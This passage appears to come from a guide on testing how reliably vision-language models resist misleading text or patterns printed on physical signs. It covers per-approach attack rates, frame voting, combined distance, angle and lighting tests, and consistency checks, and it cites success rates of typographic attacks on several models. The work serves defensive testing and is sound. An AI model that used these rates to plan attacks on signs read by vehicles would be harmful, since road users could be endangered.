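A vehicle that drives towards the sign takes a picture at every distance. If one wrong command is enough to cause harm, the relevant figure is the chance of at least one success on the way. It can't be lower than the highest single rate, so it is at least 93%. If the five outcomes were independent, it would be

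$$1-(0.64\times0.30\times0.18\times0.09\times0.07)\approx 99.98\%$$

The rates apply only to the part of the approach that the vehicle completes. If it turns off at 3 m, the chance of at least one success is at least 82%, or 97% if the attempts are independent.

Some systems act only when the model gives the same answer on several frames. The table shows the chance that the model gives the attacker's answer on enough of the five frames for such a system to act. The middle column assumes that an attack that succeeds at one distance also succeeds at every shorter distance in the same approach. The last column assumes that the attack succeeds or fails independently on each frame.

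| Frames that must agree | Success carries over to shorter distances (%) | Independent frames (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 93 | 99.98 |
| 2 of 5 | 91 | 99.3 |
| 3 of 5 | 82 | 92 |
| 4 of 5 | 70 | 63 |
| 5 of 5 | 36 | 17 |

A majority rule therefore helps little here. Requiring all five frames to agree helps much more, but if the model follows genuine signs at the same rates, it would miss most of those too. The order of the columns also reverses, so a tester who assumes the frames are independent can overstate the risk when one success is enough and understate it when nearly all the frames must agree.

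Real cameras take far more than five frames, and with that many, the two assumptions can give answers too far apart to be useful. It is better to run complete approaches and count how many end in the wrong action, much as Wang and colleagues proposed for traffic signs. Each approach counts as one trial, and 30 approaches without a successful attack are still consistent with a true success rate of up to 11%.

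### Distant, slanted and dim at once

Ling and colleagues varied distance, angle and lighting separately, so they didn't measure what happens when a sign is both distant and slanted. Moving to 4 m cut the attack's success rate on GPT-4o to about 75% of its value at the best view, and turning the sign by 45 degrees cut it to about 74%. If the two effects multiply, the attack would succeed 52% of the time at 4 m and 45 degrees. But a letter at that distance and angle looks as narrow as a head-on letter at 5.7 m, and the rate had already fallen to 36% at 5 m. If letter width limits how well the model reads the sign, the combined rate would be well below 52%.

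Li and colleagues probably also have no photos of a slanted sign in dim light. For nine of their twelve models, the front-view rate equals the rate for the bright and dim photos pooled, as it would if they took every dim photo from the front.

Wan and Wang (2026), in *M³-Test*, measured how many failures such gaps in testing can leave undetected. They made 40 separate changes to each of 1,500 picture questions, either damaging the image or introducing typing errors and similar changes into the question, and then tested all 400 combinations of an image change with a question change. Of the questions that two small Qwen models answered correctly under each change alone, the models got 26% to 29% wrong under at least one combination. Even among the questions they also answered correctly under all 25 combinations at maximum strength, they got 11% to 14% wrong under a milder one, so testing only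 the extremes would miss failures.

Fewer than 0.6% of the individual answers given under combined changes were wrong. If every answer had the same 0.6% chance of being wrong, about 91% of the questions would have failed at least once, so the errors must have been concentrated on certain questions. A tester should therefore report both the share of photos that fail and the number of signs that fail at least once. The study did not vary distance or viewing angle, so its percentages don't carry over to signs.

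The table below lists the main options for the earlier example of six distances, five angles and four light levels. The last column assumes ten signs and three repeats.

| Plan | Combinations | Photos |
|---|---|---|
| Change one condition at a time | 13 | 390 |
| Cover every pair of values | 30 | 900 |
| Choose combinations at random | 47 | 1,410 |
| Test the full grid | 120 | 3,600 |

The second plan uses a covering array, a short list of tests in which every pair of values occurs at least once, such as 5 m with 60 degrees, or 60 degrees with 4 lux. *TestifAI* (2026) states that such methods assume most failures involve only a few conditions. Thirty combinations can include at most a quarter of the possible triples, so the list may omit the most distant, most slanted and dimmest sign. A tester who worries about that case should add it by hand.

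The random plan needs no such assumption. If any six of the 120 combinations cause failures, 47 chosen at random have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Each new condition multiplies the number of tests in a full grid. Adding three levels of motion blur would raise the total to 360, while about 30 tests could still be enough for a covering array.

A search for the worst case concentrates on the combinations that seem most likely to cause a failure. In *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018), researchers ran a covering array of simulated driving scenes, picked those closest to a glancing collision and used 153 more simulations to search around them. Results from earlier models can also guide the search. With 25 tests per question, Wan and Wang found about 80% of the vulnerable questions by starting with the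 combinations that had most often caused other models to fail. Starting with the strongest changes found 65% to 68%, and using covering arrays found 53% to 57%.

The worst result in a large table is partly due to chance. Suppose an attack succeeds 10% of the time under every combination of distance, viewing angle and lighting, and a tester takes 30 independent photos under each of 120 combinations. There is about a 60% chance that, for at least one combination, the attack will succeed in 8 or more of the 30 photos (about 27%). The tester should therefore take new photos under the worst combination and report the rate from those.

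### One correct answer and sixteen

A model that answers correctly once may fail when asked again, or when a small detail changes. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured both effects with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. The researchers collected six answers to each question and calculated the chance that 16 answers, four to each variant in a family, would all be correct. The table gives percentages for four of the 18 models.

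| Model | One answer correct | All 16 correct | All 16 correct, vision questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 | 69.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 | 62.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8 | 25.6 | 21.3 |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 differ by 4 points on single answers and by 19 on consistent answers. Every model in the table solved nearly every family at least once, so a test that stops at the first correct answer would hardly distinguish between the models.

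Repeating a question and asking variants of it reveal different faults. The chance that GPT-6.2 Astra answers the same question correctly four times is 97.5%, almost the same as for one answer, so its errors recur nearly every time and repeating the question reveals little. For GPT-6 Luna, the chance drops from 74.8% for one answer to 60.9% for four, so it gets many questions wrong only some of the time. Variants are useful for testing both models because failing one question only weakly predicted failing the others in its family. Among the twelve best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any error had errors on just one of the four questions.

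More reasoning did not fix the vision errors. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its consistency from 55% to 98% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 67% to 70% on vision questions.

These figures would overstate how often models fail at everyday tasks, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of their trial models got wrong. Many of the images were also computer-generated, and none of the tests varied distance or lighting systematically. The method still transfers well to signs. For each scene, a tester can take four photos with harmless differences, such as a camera position one step to the side or a slightly higher sign, and ask about each photo four times. Extra answers are much easier to collect than extra photos. A defence should count as reliable in that scene only if all 16 answers are right, because an attacker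 may need only one success.

### Judging a claim that something is "robust"

These questions apply to a paper about an attack or a defence:

- Does the claim match the worst condition tested? Ling and colleagues' claim of robustness to viewpoint, for example, did not.
- Does the paper give distances, angles, lux readings and the letter or pattern size that reached the model?
- How many separate scenes are behind each percentage, and how wide is the interval?
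- How often does the same error occur with a blank sheet or, for a patch, a random pattern?
- Who or what decided whether a trial was a success, and did a person check a sample?
- Is the rate per photo, per video or per complete approach? For a moving system, only the last describes what happens on the way to a sign.
- Did the test combine difficult conditions, and did the authors confirm the worst result with new photos?
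- If a text attack failed, could the model read the text?
- If the paper proposes a defence, does it work at every distance where the model can read, leave genuine signs legible and hold up against attackers who know about it?
- Does the paper name the exact model version, host and test date?

A paper that answers only some of these questions can still support a narrower claim. Li and colleagues' results, for example, support the claim that printed text misled Qwen3-VL-235B in about 28 of 42 indoor photos from smart glasses at 1 m, with an interval of 52% to 79%. They don't establish that GPT-4o is safe from 2.5 m.

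### When to test again

How much a tester has to repeat depends on what changed:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Model version, reasoning setting or developer's instructions | Send all the stored photos again, with and without the attack |
| Resizing rule, host or cropping method | Recalculate the letter sizes, then send the original photos again |
| Camera, lens, exposure software or video mode | Take new photos, especially near the limits of reading |
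| Text filter or its OCR software | Repeat the tests of attacks and genuine signs at the distances where the model's reading begins to fail |

A new model can fail on photos that the old one got right, so those photos need checking too. *Can a Short Video Clip Verify a Model Fix?* (2026) scored a replacement model on every case to count both new and repaired errors. If an update corrects ten wrong answers and introduces ten new errors, the overall score stays the same, but the new errors might all involve stairs. Sending the photos to the old model twice, before the provider withdraws it, shows how many answers change by chance.

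Some changes happen without any action by the product's developer. Before Kelly and colleagues began their main tests, requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash were already going to its successor, Gemini 3.6 Flash. A developer can catch these changes by sending the model the same small set of photos every week and comparing the answers. Most of the photos should show signs near the limit of what the model can read, because a change in the model or in the resizing rule is likely to alter the answers for those signs first.
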